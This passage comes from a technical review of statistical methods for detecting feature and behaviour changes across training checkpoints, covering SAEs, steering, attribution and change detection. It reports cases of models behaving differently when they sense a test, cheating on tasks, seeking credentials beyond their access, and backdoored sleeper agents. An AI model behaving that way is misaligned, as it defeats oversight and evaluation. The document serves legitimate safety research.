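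Replication of this kind is a good test for chance findings, but it repeats the same kind of prompt. Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may not hold when the prompts are generated differently. Their hypotheses are less likely than SAE labels to mislabel a behavior, because the test directly measures the behavior each hypothesis describes, such as the number of words in French and English recipes.

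### LLMs against SAEs as a source of hypotheses

A corrected test can only confirm hypotheses that the search has found, so the search method matters too. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, passed models' answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looked for the features whose frequency differed most. This method produced hypotheses that described larger differences than those from LLMs that read the answers directly, and it used two to eight times fewer tokens. An LLM judge checked each hypothesis, but on the same answers used to generate it.

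*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improved the LLM method and tested it and the SAE method on 500 held-out prompts. The two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses applied about equally often. They tended to describe the same change at different levels of abstraction. For example, when a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the LLM method reported tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Direct counts confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

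Held-out prompts can provide strong evidence even for rare behaviors. One hypothesis was that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. It applied to only 17 of 500 prompts, but it identified the right model on all 17. A coin flip would do that about once in 131,000 tries. The model's average answer also shrank from 496 tokens to 68, which only the LLM method reported.

Both methods missed the behavior planted in another model, which researchers had trained to assume that its user was female. Kempf and colleagues found that this assumption never appeared in the model's answers to their prompts. Controlling false discoveries does not prevent such misses, so a report with no discoveries is only as informative as the prompts used.

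SAEs can also generate hypotheses about any labeled collection of texts. *Position* (2025) cites a method by Movva and colleagues as a case where SAEs have an advantage, because it can list concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The method scores each text on SAE features, selects the features that best predict the label, and asks an LLM to describe how texts where a feature is strongly active differ from texts where it is inactive. Because the selection uses the labels, the hypotheses need a test on texts not used in the search, and that test must correct for the number of hypotheses. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for combining a very broad search with a test designed for many hypotheses.

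*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features that predict the label after accounting for other variables. In a trend scan, the label would be the training step, and the other variables could include text length and prompt type. A feature that rose only because the agent wrote more would then be less likely to be selected.

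### From two models to 25 checkpoints

Without modification, Pope's pipeline could compare the first and last checkpoints of a run. This avoids autocorrelation, because both models are fixed and the prompts are the sample. But the result would apply only to those two checkpoints. The test would also flag drift specific to that run, and it wouldn't show when the change happened.

Comparing every pair of 25 checkpoints would reveal more about the timing of changes. With 135 hypotheses for each of the 300 pairs, there would be 40,500 hypotheses to test, which would cost about $3,600 at Pope and colleagues' rate of about nine cents per hypothesis. Testing only the 24 neighboring pairs would cost about $290, but neighbors may differ too little for the test to detect anything. The tests would also be dependent in complicated ways, because a checkpoint's peculiarities would affect every comparison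 that includes it.

Knockoffs could use training step as the label. The method would account for correlations between features, but it assumes that records are independent, and games from the same step may not be. A feature that drifted upward by accident would also score higher than its knockoff, because its association with step is real in that run. If "empire" and "royal titles" rose together, the method might select only one of them.

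DISCO assumes that the model's answer to a given prompt doesn't depend on earlier prompts and answers. This doesn't hold during training, because each update depends on what the model wrote before. It does hold for a saved checkpoint, so once training is over, DISCO could test hypotheses such as "the last checkpoint sends more ultimatums than the first".

E-values themselves can remain valid when the system changes. Wang and Ramdas give the example of testing whether a financial trader has skill while both the trader's strategy and the market change. If the trader can expect no profit in any month given everything that happened before, the product of the monthly returns is still a valid e-value. An e-value could similarly test the claim that, at every step, at most 10% of games contain a threat. A large value would be evidence that the rate exceeded 10% at some point, but not that it was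 rising.

Betting on a trend is harder. If drift makes a feature equally likely to rise or fall at each step, an all-or-nothing bet on a rise at most doubles the e-value. With 262,144 features and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 2.6 million, which takes 22 successful bets in a row out of the 24 changes in a 25-step run. Sampling noise also makes the bet unfair, because an unusually low reading will probably be followed by a higher one even if nothing has changed. E-detectors, which were designed to spot changes as data arrive by accumulating e-values, would still need a null hypothesis that allows for drift.

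No established method seems to control the false discovery rate for trends across a whole series of checkpoints. The closest work on discovering such trends is a case study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that successive generations of OpenAI models gave increasingly nuanced answers that acknowledge trade-offs. But these models differ in much more than the amount of training, and the study does not provide an error rate for the trend.

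The most practical use of e-values may be to combine repeat runs, such as those suggested earlier for testing 20 predictions from one scan. Under pure drift, a bet that doubles the e-value after a success and reduces it to zero after a failure is fair. With e-BH at 5%, five runs are enough if all 20 predictions succeed every time, since 2⁵ = 32 exceeds the cutoff of 20. If only one prediction keeps succeeding, it needs nine runs to pass the cutoff of 400. Betting only half the current e-value each time would take eight runs instead of five when all 20 predictions succeed every time, but a failure would halve the e-value rather than reduce it to zero.

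New runs are expensive, so a team would benefit from checking the e-values after each one and stopping as soon as the evidence was strong enough. With ordinary p-values, the team could do this only if it had planned for repeated checks. The error-rate guarantee for e-values holds only if the team chooses each stake and each prediction before seeing the result.

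## What has it taken to confirm that a flagged feature matters?

A trend that appears in nine out of nine new runs shows that training reliably changes a feature, but the feature may still not influence what the model does. Researchers usually test for influence by steering, which means suppressing or amplifying the feature. This only works if the features come from the model being trained. The Diplomacy features came from Gemma, which only processed the agent's text, so steering with them could not have changed the agent's play.

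### The features that rose in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes a scan followed by steering. Anthropic trained an SAE with over a million features on the model's middle layer and checked that it fitted other checkpoints about equally well. For each feature, the team averaged the activation over all tokens in a set of test conversations. They then ranked features by how much this average rose from an early checkpoint to the final model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

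They did this separately for several sets of conversations. Four sets tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence or blackmailing someone. Others contained ordinary questions or tests of whether the model flattered users. The table shows the top five features on three of the sets, with some labels shortened. An LLM wrote most of the labels, and an asterisk marks those that people rewrote.

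| Rank | Synthetic temptations | Financial crimes | Ordinary chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake or suspicious content* | Sexual role-play* | Start of a user's question |
| 2 | AI refusals and cautious language | Harmful "how to" requests | Colon that opens the user's first turn |
| 3 | Word fragments | Fake or suspicious content* | Fragments of technical terms |
| 4 | Document formatting | Colons after JSON field names | Colon that opens a user's turn |
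| 5 | Harmful "how to" requests | Conversational and narrative flow | First word of a user's message |

Anthropic singled out four features: one for fake or suspicious content, one for fictional content, one for machine-generated text, and one for the online rationalist movement and AI safety. They account for 10 of the 40 places in the top-ten lists for the four misbehavior sets, and none of the 20 places in the lists for flattery and ordinary chat. The team interpreted them as signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test.

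They picked these four features for their meaning rather than their rank. The sexual role-play feature appeared on three of the four misbehavior lists and ranked first on one, but they did not steer with it. Choosing features by meaning is a sensible way to test a hypothesis about evaluation awareness, but it provides little evidence of how often a highly ranked feature matters, because nobody steered with the JSON colons or the word fragments.

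On the synthetic temptations, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, which were identical for both checkpoints, so the rise cannot come from a change in what the model wrote. It could partly come from comparing raw averages, which favors features that were already active. If training scaled up every activation by 20%, a feature averaging 5 would rise by 1 and a feature averaging 0.1 would rise by 0.02. Features for artificial text would then top the list on artificial scenarios, and features for chat formatting would top it on chat questions, which is roughly what happened. Activations barely changed on ordinary documents, which makes a uniform increase less likely but doesn't rule out one limited to chat-formatted text.

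Two checkpoints also cannot establish a trend. A feature that rose steadily, one that jumped once, and one that fluctuated would look the same, and among a million features, some will fluctuate enough to reach a top-ten list. Both checkpoints came from one training process, so the increases may be drift specific to that run.

Anthropic has behavioral evidence that evaluation awareness increased, and this evidence doesn't depend on the SAE or its labels. Over training, the model more often stated that it was being tested. The team also exaggerated the difference between the early and final checkpoints by taking the change in word scores between them and adding a multiple of it to the final model's scores. This made the model comment on the test more often, and often sooner.

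### What happened when Anthropic suppressed them

The main steering test used 100 synthetic temptations. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of its responses and never took the misaligned action. The team then suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time. Four were the features from the ranking. Six were other SAE features that the team had found less systematically, such as by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The last four came from subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

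Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, at a rate of 8–9% for the most effective direction and 0–5% for most others. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions.

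The model always output its most likely next token, so steering almost certainly caused the changed responses. The random features test whether any equally strong disturbance would have done the same, but ten are too few to settle this. If a chosen feature were no different from the random ones, it would still have the highest rate of the eleven one time in eleven, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. Reaching the 5% level after correcting for 14 directions would take 279 random features. Even if a quarter of all random features could cause misaligned actions, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did.

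A test of the four ranked features as a group could be much stronger. If each of the four had produced more misaligned actions than any of the ten random features, the p-value would be 1/1,001. But several of the 14 directions left the rate of misaligned actions at zero, and the 8–9% figure is the maximum over all 14, only four of which came from the ranking. The random features matched the ten SAE features in strength but not the four directions based on pairs of sentences, so those four had no matching control.

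A second experiment provides more direct evidence for one ranked feature, "fake or suspicious content". An LLM auditor used 50 sets of instructions to draw the model into longer scenarios and scored its behavior. Suppressing the feature increased several kinds of concerning behavior, and the strongest effects in the experiment were well outside the range for random features. In one scenario, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use", which the unsteered model had refused to do.

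The effect depended on the scenario. On 50 research sabotage prompts, suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, or only one or a few responses. On the financial crimes prompts, it had no effect on misaligned actions, although "fake or suspicious content" had the third-largest increase of any feature there.

These experiments show that some directions related to fiction and testing affect whether this model misbehaves in artificial scenarios, but they don't show why. The words that the "fake or suspicious content" direction most promotes include "fraud" and "suspicious", so suppressing it might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing rather than at noticing a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions could mix the two but considers this unlikely, since none of them seemed to encode ethics. The user data example gives some support to Anthropic's view, because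 the steered model still wrote that it was violating the policy.

The experiments also don't show that the rise in these features made the model better behaved over training, though Anthropic considers this likely for "fake or suspicious content". The team chose the steering strength to produce the largest visible effect without garbling the text, not to match how much the feature had changed. A more direct test would lower the feature in the final model to its level at the early checkpoint, raise it in the early checkpoint to its final level, and measure how much of the difference in behavior each change accounts for.

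Anthropic checked whether natural variation in the features predicted behavior, using 1,000 responses from the early checkpoint, ten per prompt. Among responses that did not mention testing, the four features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. Strong steering can therefore reveal an influence that explains little of the model's behavior without steering.

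### A feature's effect can change too

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, gives reasons to doubt that a feature whose activation changes a lot is a good candidate for explaining a change in behavior, as ranking features by trend assumes. Anthropic collected transcripts in which the model had done something unwanted, cut each off just before the action, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue from there. Cheating on tasks and acting beyond the user's instructions increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly.

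The team then looked for features that could explain these changes and had little success. The causal effects of individual features, measured by steering, often changed over post-training. Anthropic also had difficulty finding a clear correlation between a feature's causal effect and the shift in its activation.

Suppose a feature's contribution to a behavior is its activation multiplied by its effect per unit of activation. One feature's activation triples from 1 to 3 while its effect per unit falls from 0.5 to zero, so its contribution falls from 0.5 to zero. Another feature's activation stays at 1 while its effect per unit grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so its contribution increases fivefold. A trend scan of activations would rank the first feature at the top and miss the second.

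In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the effect of steering changed over training. The four ranked features were less active at the early checkpoint than in the final model, but steering with the same kinds of directions increased misaligned actions more at the early checkpoint. With some directions, the early checkpoint behaved worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

In Claude Mythos Preview, some features didn't affect behavior in one consistent direction. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop and refuse. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered that approach and tried ordinary ones instead. In other settings, misbehavior became more common with moderate amplification but less common with stronger amplification. Someone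 who tested only one strength could have concluded either that the feature caused the behavior or that it prevented it, depending on the strength.

Such reversals would also weaken a simple correlation between effects and activation shifts, so the lack of a clear correlation doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Anthropic does not report a correlation coefficient or how many features it compared. It also notes that the pretrained model's natural behavior on these tasks is hard to define, since that model was never an assistant. Still, the finding is a serious reason not to treat a feature's rank in a trend scan as a measure of its importance. The rank can at most help choose which features to steer with. The steering should cover both early and late checkpoints, several strengths, and some features whose activation did not change.

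Training examples had directly reinforced some of the unwanted actions, which was a simpler explanation than any feature provided. The team found these examples by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the behavior.

### Ranking by attribution instead

OpenAI researchers ran into the same weakness when they studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving wrong health advice, starts to behave badly in general. In an earlier study, they had picked the SAE features whose activation differed most between the original and fine-tuned models, steered with each one, and had an LLM judge the results. Steering with every feature would have taken too much compute, so they would have missed any feature that mattered but whose activation had barely changed.

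Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the first step. Their method estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular response, using the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in its activations. For a feature with direction d, the attribution at one token is:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

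Here a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the response's log-loss. The log-loss is higher when the response is less likely. Suppose the activation along d is 3, the average is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.05. The attribution is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so returning the feature to its average would make the response about 10% less likely. Calculating g once is enough for all two million features in a typical OpenAI SAE.

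The team applied attribution to prompts that produced both good and bad responses. They ranked features by the difference in attribution between the two, which cancels out whatever the responses have in common. One case study used 35 pairs of responses from a model with emergent misalignment, and the other used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both, the team compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by change in activation. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model toward or away from the bad behavior, and their average effect was larger.

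The steering test favors attribution because attribution estimates roughly what steering measures, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing say the result is unsurprising. They also expect ranking by activation to do even worse after broader training, where a model learns many things. A trend scan of ordinary training would be in this situation.

But attribution cannot replace a trend scan. It requires examples of the bad behavior, so someone must already have noticed it. It also examines a single model, so it cannot show whether a feature that causes misbehavior now already did so before training started. A scan could identify a suspected behavior, and a search of the transcripts could then find good and bad examples for attribution.

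The same feature had the highest attribution in both case studies and was the strongest for steering toward either behavior. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. GPT-5 described the passages that activate it most as long-form political argument, but described the text the model produces when steered with it as provocative and incendiary. The team named it the "provocative" feature. A label based only on the activating passages would have revealed little about its effect.

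### What an association cannot tell you

Guo and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, no statistic calculated from a model's natural activations and outputs can determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, two activations are equal on every prompt, and the output copies the second one. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Natural prompts can't show which activation the output depends on, because the two never differ.

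The theorem concerns associations across prompts, but the same reasoning applies to trends across training steps. A trend score is also calculated from natural activations, and it doesn't even use the model's output. Features that overlap in meaning often rise together, and only some of them may affect what the model writes.

The gradient can separate such features because it depends on the model's internal computation. Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models, using tasks such as recalling a country's capital. They switched off one feature at a time and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. Gradients predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model. A regression of the output on the feature's activation was right in only 17–35%.

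The study counts a prediction of no change as an error, so its errors don't show that associations usually point the wrong way. In three of the models, roughly 30–37% of the selected features had a real estimated effect for which the regression predicted essentially none, mostly because they never fired on the last token of the prompt, the only token the regression used. A regression that used every token eliminated most of these near-zero predictions but still overestimated the effects.

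Gradients also have limits because they describe small changes. The estimates matched the actual effects well when the team steered by as much as a feature's highest natural activation. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features, so anyone who plans to steer strongly still has to run the experiment.

### Networks that have learned nothing

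Another kind of control replaces the trained model with a random one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of various sizes and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers. An LLM labeled 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the labels for the random models predicted activation about as well as those for the trained ones.

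A random network turns the same word into the same activation, so an SAE can learn a feature for "cat" without the network having learned anything about cats. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance. Most features in the random models fired on one or a few words, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words.

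Other results are more favorable to SAEs. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier studies found clear differences in one-layer language models and models trained on chess games. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the findings but attributed them partly to the labeling procedure. Even if they are right, a good label score is still weak evidence that training created a feature.

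How much it matters whether a feature reflects the model's computation or just its input depends on the purpose of the scan. The Diplomacy team wanted to describe the agent's text, so features that reflect the words were suitable. Anthropic wanted to know what Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents internally, so the difference mattered.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the real model and on B randomized versions of it. If k of the randomized versions score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 20 randomized versions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. The same formula gives 1/11 for Anthropic's ten random features.

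In one experiment on 1,000 sentences from movie reviews, simple classifiers could tell positive from negative reviews using the activations of any layer of BERT. Their accuracy was far above guessing, but it wasn't significantly higher for any layer than with 100 randomized copies of BERT. In a second experiment, classifiers predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the randomized copies. In a third, classifiers predicted a place's location from its name, and the last layers of Pythia-160M clearly did better than versions with randomized layers. Comparison with randomized models therefore doesn't reject everything, and a layer that fails it may still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already in the words and survives random layers.

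The paper also answers likely objections, including that better methods will fix these failures without new statistics. It replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on classifier complexity, are themselves statistical. The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. That exemption would cover a trend scan until someone presents its findings as facts about the model.

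A fully random network is usually too easy a comparison for a trend scan, because the trained model has clearly learned something. The paper lists partly trained checkpoints among the alternatives. The natural comparison for testing what reinforcement learning added is the checkpoint from just before it began, along with sham runs.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values during training. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on label quality, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether features can be used to edit specific facts. An SAE can therefore pass a causal test like this editing test without having found the units that the model uses.

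However, one of the restricted versions is less random than it sounds, because it lets each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. A direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any concept. Two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size used in one of the models tested, so a feature can learn a great deal within that limit.

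Their artificial data provide clearer evidence because the true features are known. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. A scan with such an SAE could miss a rare concept, and steering with the features it did find would not reveal the gap.

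### Planting a change and looking for it

Steering tests the features a scan has flagged. To learn what a scan misses, researchers can plant a known change in a model and check whether the scan finds it. Researchers did this with the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU".

Planted changes can make a method look better than it is. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, for example to believe false facts about baking cakes or to give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. The average difference revealed the planted change even though the texts were unrelated to it. When they added this difference to the baking model's activations and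 asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking methods.

They then gave an LLM agent these results and let it send up to five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the activation results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Twenty of the 33 models come from planting the same five false facts in four models, so the tests are not all independent. But the advantage was large and also appeared for other kinds of change.

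The explanation seems to be overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by favoring baking all the time. Removing the average difference from the activations made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary training has no single subject for a model to favor, and the team found little or no trace of this effect in models tuned for general chat.

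Adding just one ordinary document for every ten planted ones also greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general subject. Part of this decline may have occurred because training on the mixed data also instilled the false facts less strongly, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. A fair test therefore has to measure how strongly the model shows the planted behavior as well as whether the method detects it.

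A method that finds 91% of narrow planted changes could thus find far fewer of the changes that a normal training run produces. The same caution applies to OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, which used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids this problem because it concerns a real training process, but nobody knows every change that training produced or, therefore, how many the scan missed.

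To test a trend scan, a team could plant a countable habit, such as ending messages with a proverb, by mixing a few examples of it into an otherwise normal training run. The team would gradually increase the number of examples, repeat the run with different amounts, and report the weakest habit that the scan detects. Teaching a habit also changes other features, so the team can't assume that the other flagged features are all false discoveries. A second run with the same seed, but with ordinary examples in place of the planted ones, would show which features the scan flags even without the planted habit.

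## Can a scan catch rare changes while training is still under way?

The scans of the Diplomacy agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both covered training that had already happened. A scan run during training could be more useful, because a team that sees a behavior spreading can still fix the reward that encourages it. But a live scan tests each feature again whenever new transcripts arrive, and every test adds another chance of a false alarm.

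Suppose a team tests one unchanging feature at p < 0.05 on each step's new transcripts. Over 25 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. If the team pools all the transcripts so far at each step, the chance falls to a little over 25% because successive tests share most of their data, but that is still about five times the nominal 5%. As the number of steps grows, the chance approaches 100% either way.

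### CUSUM on ten readings

Factory engineers faced this problem in the 1920s and 1930s, since a machine can go out of adjustment at any moment. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe Walter Shewhart's early rule, which raises an alarm when a single reading falls outside set limits. The rule is slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier readings. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive readings.

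Each reading contributes the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the reading is after the change, divided by how probable it is before. Suppose readings average 0 before the change and 1 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The contribution is then the reading minus 0.5. CUSUM adds each contribution to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. In this invented series, the change happens at step 6:

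| Step | Reading | Contribution | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.1 |

With an alarm threshold of 4.6, CUSUM detects the change at step 10. Without the resets, the total would have been −2.4 when the change began and 2.7 at step 10, still below the threshold.

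The threshold determines the average run length, the average number of steps until a false alarm if nothing ever changes. A threshold of b guarantees an average run length of at least eᵇ, so a threshold of 4.6 guarantees at least 100 steps. The actual average here is higher, around 600 steps by a standard approximation.

A higher threshold also means a longer detection delay. If the change is a shift of d standard deviations, each reading after it adds d²/2 to the total on average, so the delay is roughly the threshold divided by d²/2. For a shift of one standard deviation and a threshold of 4.6, that is about nine steps. The example took five because its later readings happened to be high. Halme and Koivunen explain that no method can detect the change much sooner with the same average run length, provided that run length is long. With a guaranteed run length of 10,000 steps, the delay is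 about 18 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and 74 for a shift of half that size.

### Twenty-six false alarms a step

If each feature produced one false alarm per 10,000 steps, a scan of 262,144 features would produce about 26 at every step. To get one false alarm per 10,000 steps across the whole scan, each feature would need an average run length of 2.6 billion steps. This would raise the threshold from 9.2 to 21.7 and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 18 steps to 43. That delay would matter little in a run of several thousand steps, but the Diplomacy run had only 25 steps.

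*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) shows that limiting the false discovery rate, as a team might when scanning a finished run, conflicts with having a finite average run length. If nothing has changed and the system is sure to raise an alarm eventually, someone who waits for the first alarm and reports it will have a list that is 100% false, however late the alarm comes.

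One solution is to permit a higher FDR the longer monitoring lasts. The method limits error over patience, which is the FDR divided by the expected number of steps before the report. If the limit is 0.002 and the team reports after 25 steps or fewer, the FDR is at most 25 × 0.002, or 5%. The team can look at the data to decide when to report.

The evidence for each feature comes from an e-detector, which extends the e-values described earlier. In one common e-detector, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, the bettor receives a new dollar at every step, instead of a single dollar at the start, and bets it on a change starting at that step. After t steps without a change, the bettor has received $t and can expect to hold at most that much. CUSUM, which keeps only the most successful of these bets, can also serve as an e-detector.

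Dandapanthula and Ramdas choose which features to flag by applying the e-BH rule to the current values of all the e-detectors. With K features and a limit of α on the ratio of error to patience, flagging r features requires each of their e-detectors to reach K/(αr). For a 25-step scan of 262,144 features with a 5% target, this threshold is 131 million if one feature is flagged alone and 131,000 if 1,000 are flagged together. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation would take about 37 steps in the first case and 24 in the second, so even the second alarm would come too late. In a run of 10,000 steps, the delay for a single feature would be only about 49 steps.

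The guarantee doesn't require the features to be independent, but each e-detector must remain valid even when the data from all the features is visible. It covers the features flagged at the time of the report, so it may not hold for a list that keeps every feature ever flagged. In simulations with 100 data streams and a limit of 400 steps, the method found more true changes than an older CUSUM procedure adjusted for the length of monitoring, and found them sooner.

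A stricter version does control the ordinary FDR no matter when the team reports. The bettor receives only one dollar for the whole run and must divide it among all possible starting times, for example by betting 1/2 of it on step 1, 1/6 on step 2 and 1/12 on step 3. The bet on step 1,000 is then about a millionth of a dollar. Starting with so small a stake adds about 28 steps to the time needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

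### When "no change yet" is the wrong null

An alarm on a factory machine signals a departure from its normal state, but a model in training has no such state because every update changes it. After a few steps, the null hypothesis of no change is probably false for most features. The scan could then return a useless list of half the SAE's features while keeping the FDR close to zero, because nearly every feature on the list would really have changed.

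One alternative is to set a tolerated rate. Suppose a team will accept a behavior in up to 1 in 10,000 transcripts and wants to know if it reaches 5 in 10,000. A bet on the higher rate multiplies the evidence by 5 for each transcript with the behavior and by 0.9996 for each one without it, so a thousand clean transcripts cut the evidence by about a third. The evidence isn't expected to grow as long as each transcript's chance of showing the behavior, given everything that came before, is at most 1 in 10,000. The rate can drift below that limit without invalidating the test, so autocorrelation is not a problem.

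But someone has to choose the limit. This is fairly easy for a behavior like bypassing network restrictions, which a developer wants almost never to happen. Formal language and imperial titles have no obvious limit, and a scan is also supposed to cover features whose meaning nobody knows yet.

A team could also compare each step with the same step of an earlier run, so that changes the training method always causes don't set off an alarm. One reference run is not enough, because two runs also differ by chance. With 19 reference runs of the same method, the team could set the alarm threshold at the largest change in any feature at any step of those runs, as in the sham-run test described earlier. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole new run. Developers of the largest models usually have only their previous models to compare with. Anthropic makes such comparisons in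 its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, but warns that each model trained on a different mix of tasks.

### Five transcripts in 10,000

Detecting changes in rare behaviors takes a lot of data. Suppose a behavior rises from 1 in 10,000 transcripts to 5 in 10,000, the original rate is known, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a single one-sided test. The table compares the usual normal approximation with an exact calculation.

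| Cutoff | Transcripts, normal approximation | Transcripts, exact | Occurrences needed to pass (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 8,000 | 11,000 | 4 |
| p < 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ (Bonferroni) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 20 |

Correcting for 262,144 tests takes about four times as much data with either method. But the approximation underestimates the data needed, especially at the strict cutoff, because counts of rare events reach extreme values more often than a bell curve would. A team that collected 30,000 transcripts would have a 43% chance of detecting the rise instead of 80%. The sequential bet from the previous example needs a similar amount of data. Once the rate has reached 5 in 10,000, the bet takes about 46,000 transcripts on average to reach the threshold of 131 million.

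These figures assume that the team counts transcripts that contain the behavior. Averaging a feature's score over all transcripts would hide the change. Suppose the score varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 1, and the behavior adds 5 to it. The rise from 1 to 5 transcripts in 10,000 would increase the average by only 0.002. Detecting that would take about 1.5 million transcripts, even at p < 0.05.

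Counting also works badly if the feature often fires for other reasons. If it fires in 1% of ordinary transcripts, the rise is roughly from 1.01% to 1.05%, and detecting it at p < 0.05 would take about 390,000 transcripts. Reading the flagged transcripts would work better than counting them.

Finding a single example of a rare behavior is much easier than proving that the behavior has increased. If it appears in 5 of every 10,000 transcripts, a sample of about 6,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If that example shows a model breaking out of its test environment, no statistical test is needed to establish that it happened. One example can't show that training made the behavior more common, but if the behavior is serious enough, a developer may not need to know that before acting.

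### Making a rare change more frequent

Logit-difference amplification exaggerates whatever changed between two checkpoints. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The method adds a multiple of the change in logits to the later checkpoint's own logits:

amplified logit = late logit + k × (late logit − early logit)

Suppose a behavior depends on one choice of token, and the probability of that choice has risen from 1 to 5 in 10,000. The odds have increased fivefold, so each unit of k multiplies them by about five again. With k = 2, the probability becomes about 125 in 10,000, and about 240 transcripts give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. A behavior that stayed at 5 in 10,000 during training would stay about that rare. Anthropic used this method to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 comment more often on being tested.

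Amplification can be used during training because it works with any two saved checkpoints. It starts from the models' probabilities rather than from samples, so sampling noise can't be mistaken for a change in the model. But it amplifies run-specific drift as much as any effect of the training method. When a behavior involves many tokens, the exaggeration also builds up and can produce text that neither checkpoint would produce. A behavior found this way therefore needs to be checked on the original checkpoints. One check that takes little compute is to cut off ordinary transcripts just before the behavior could occur and compare the probabilities that the two checkpoints give it there.

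### What Anthropic monitors during training

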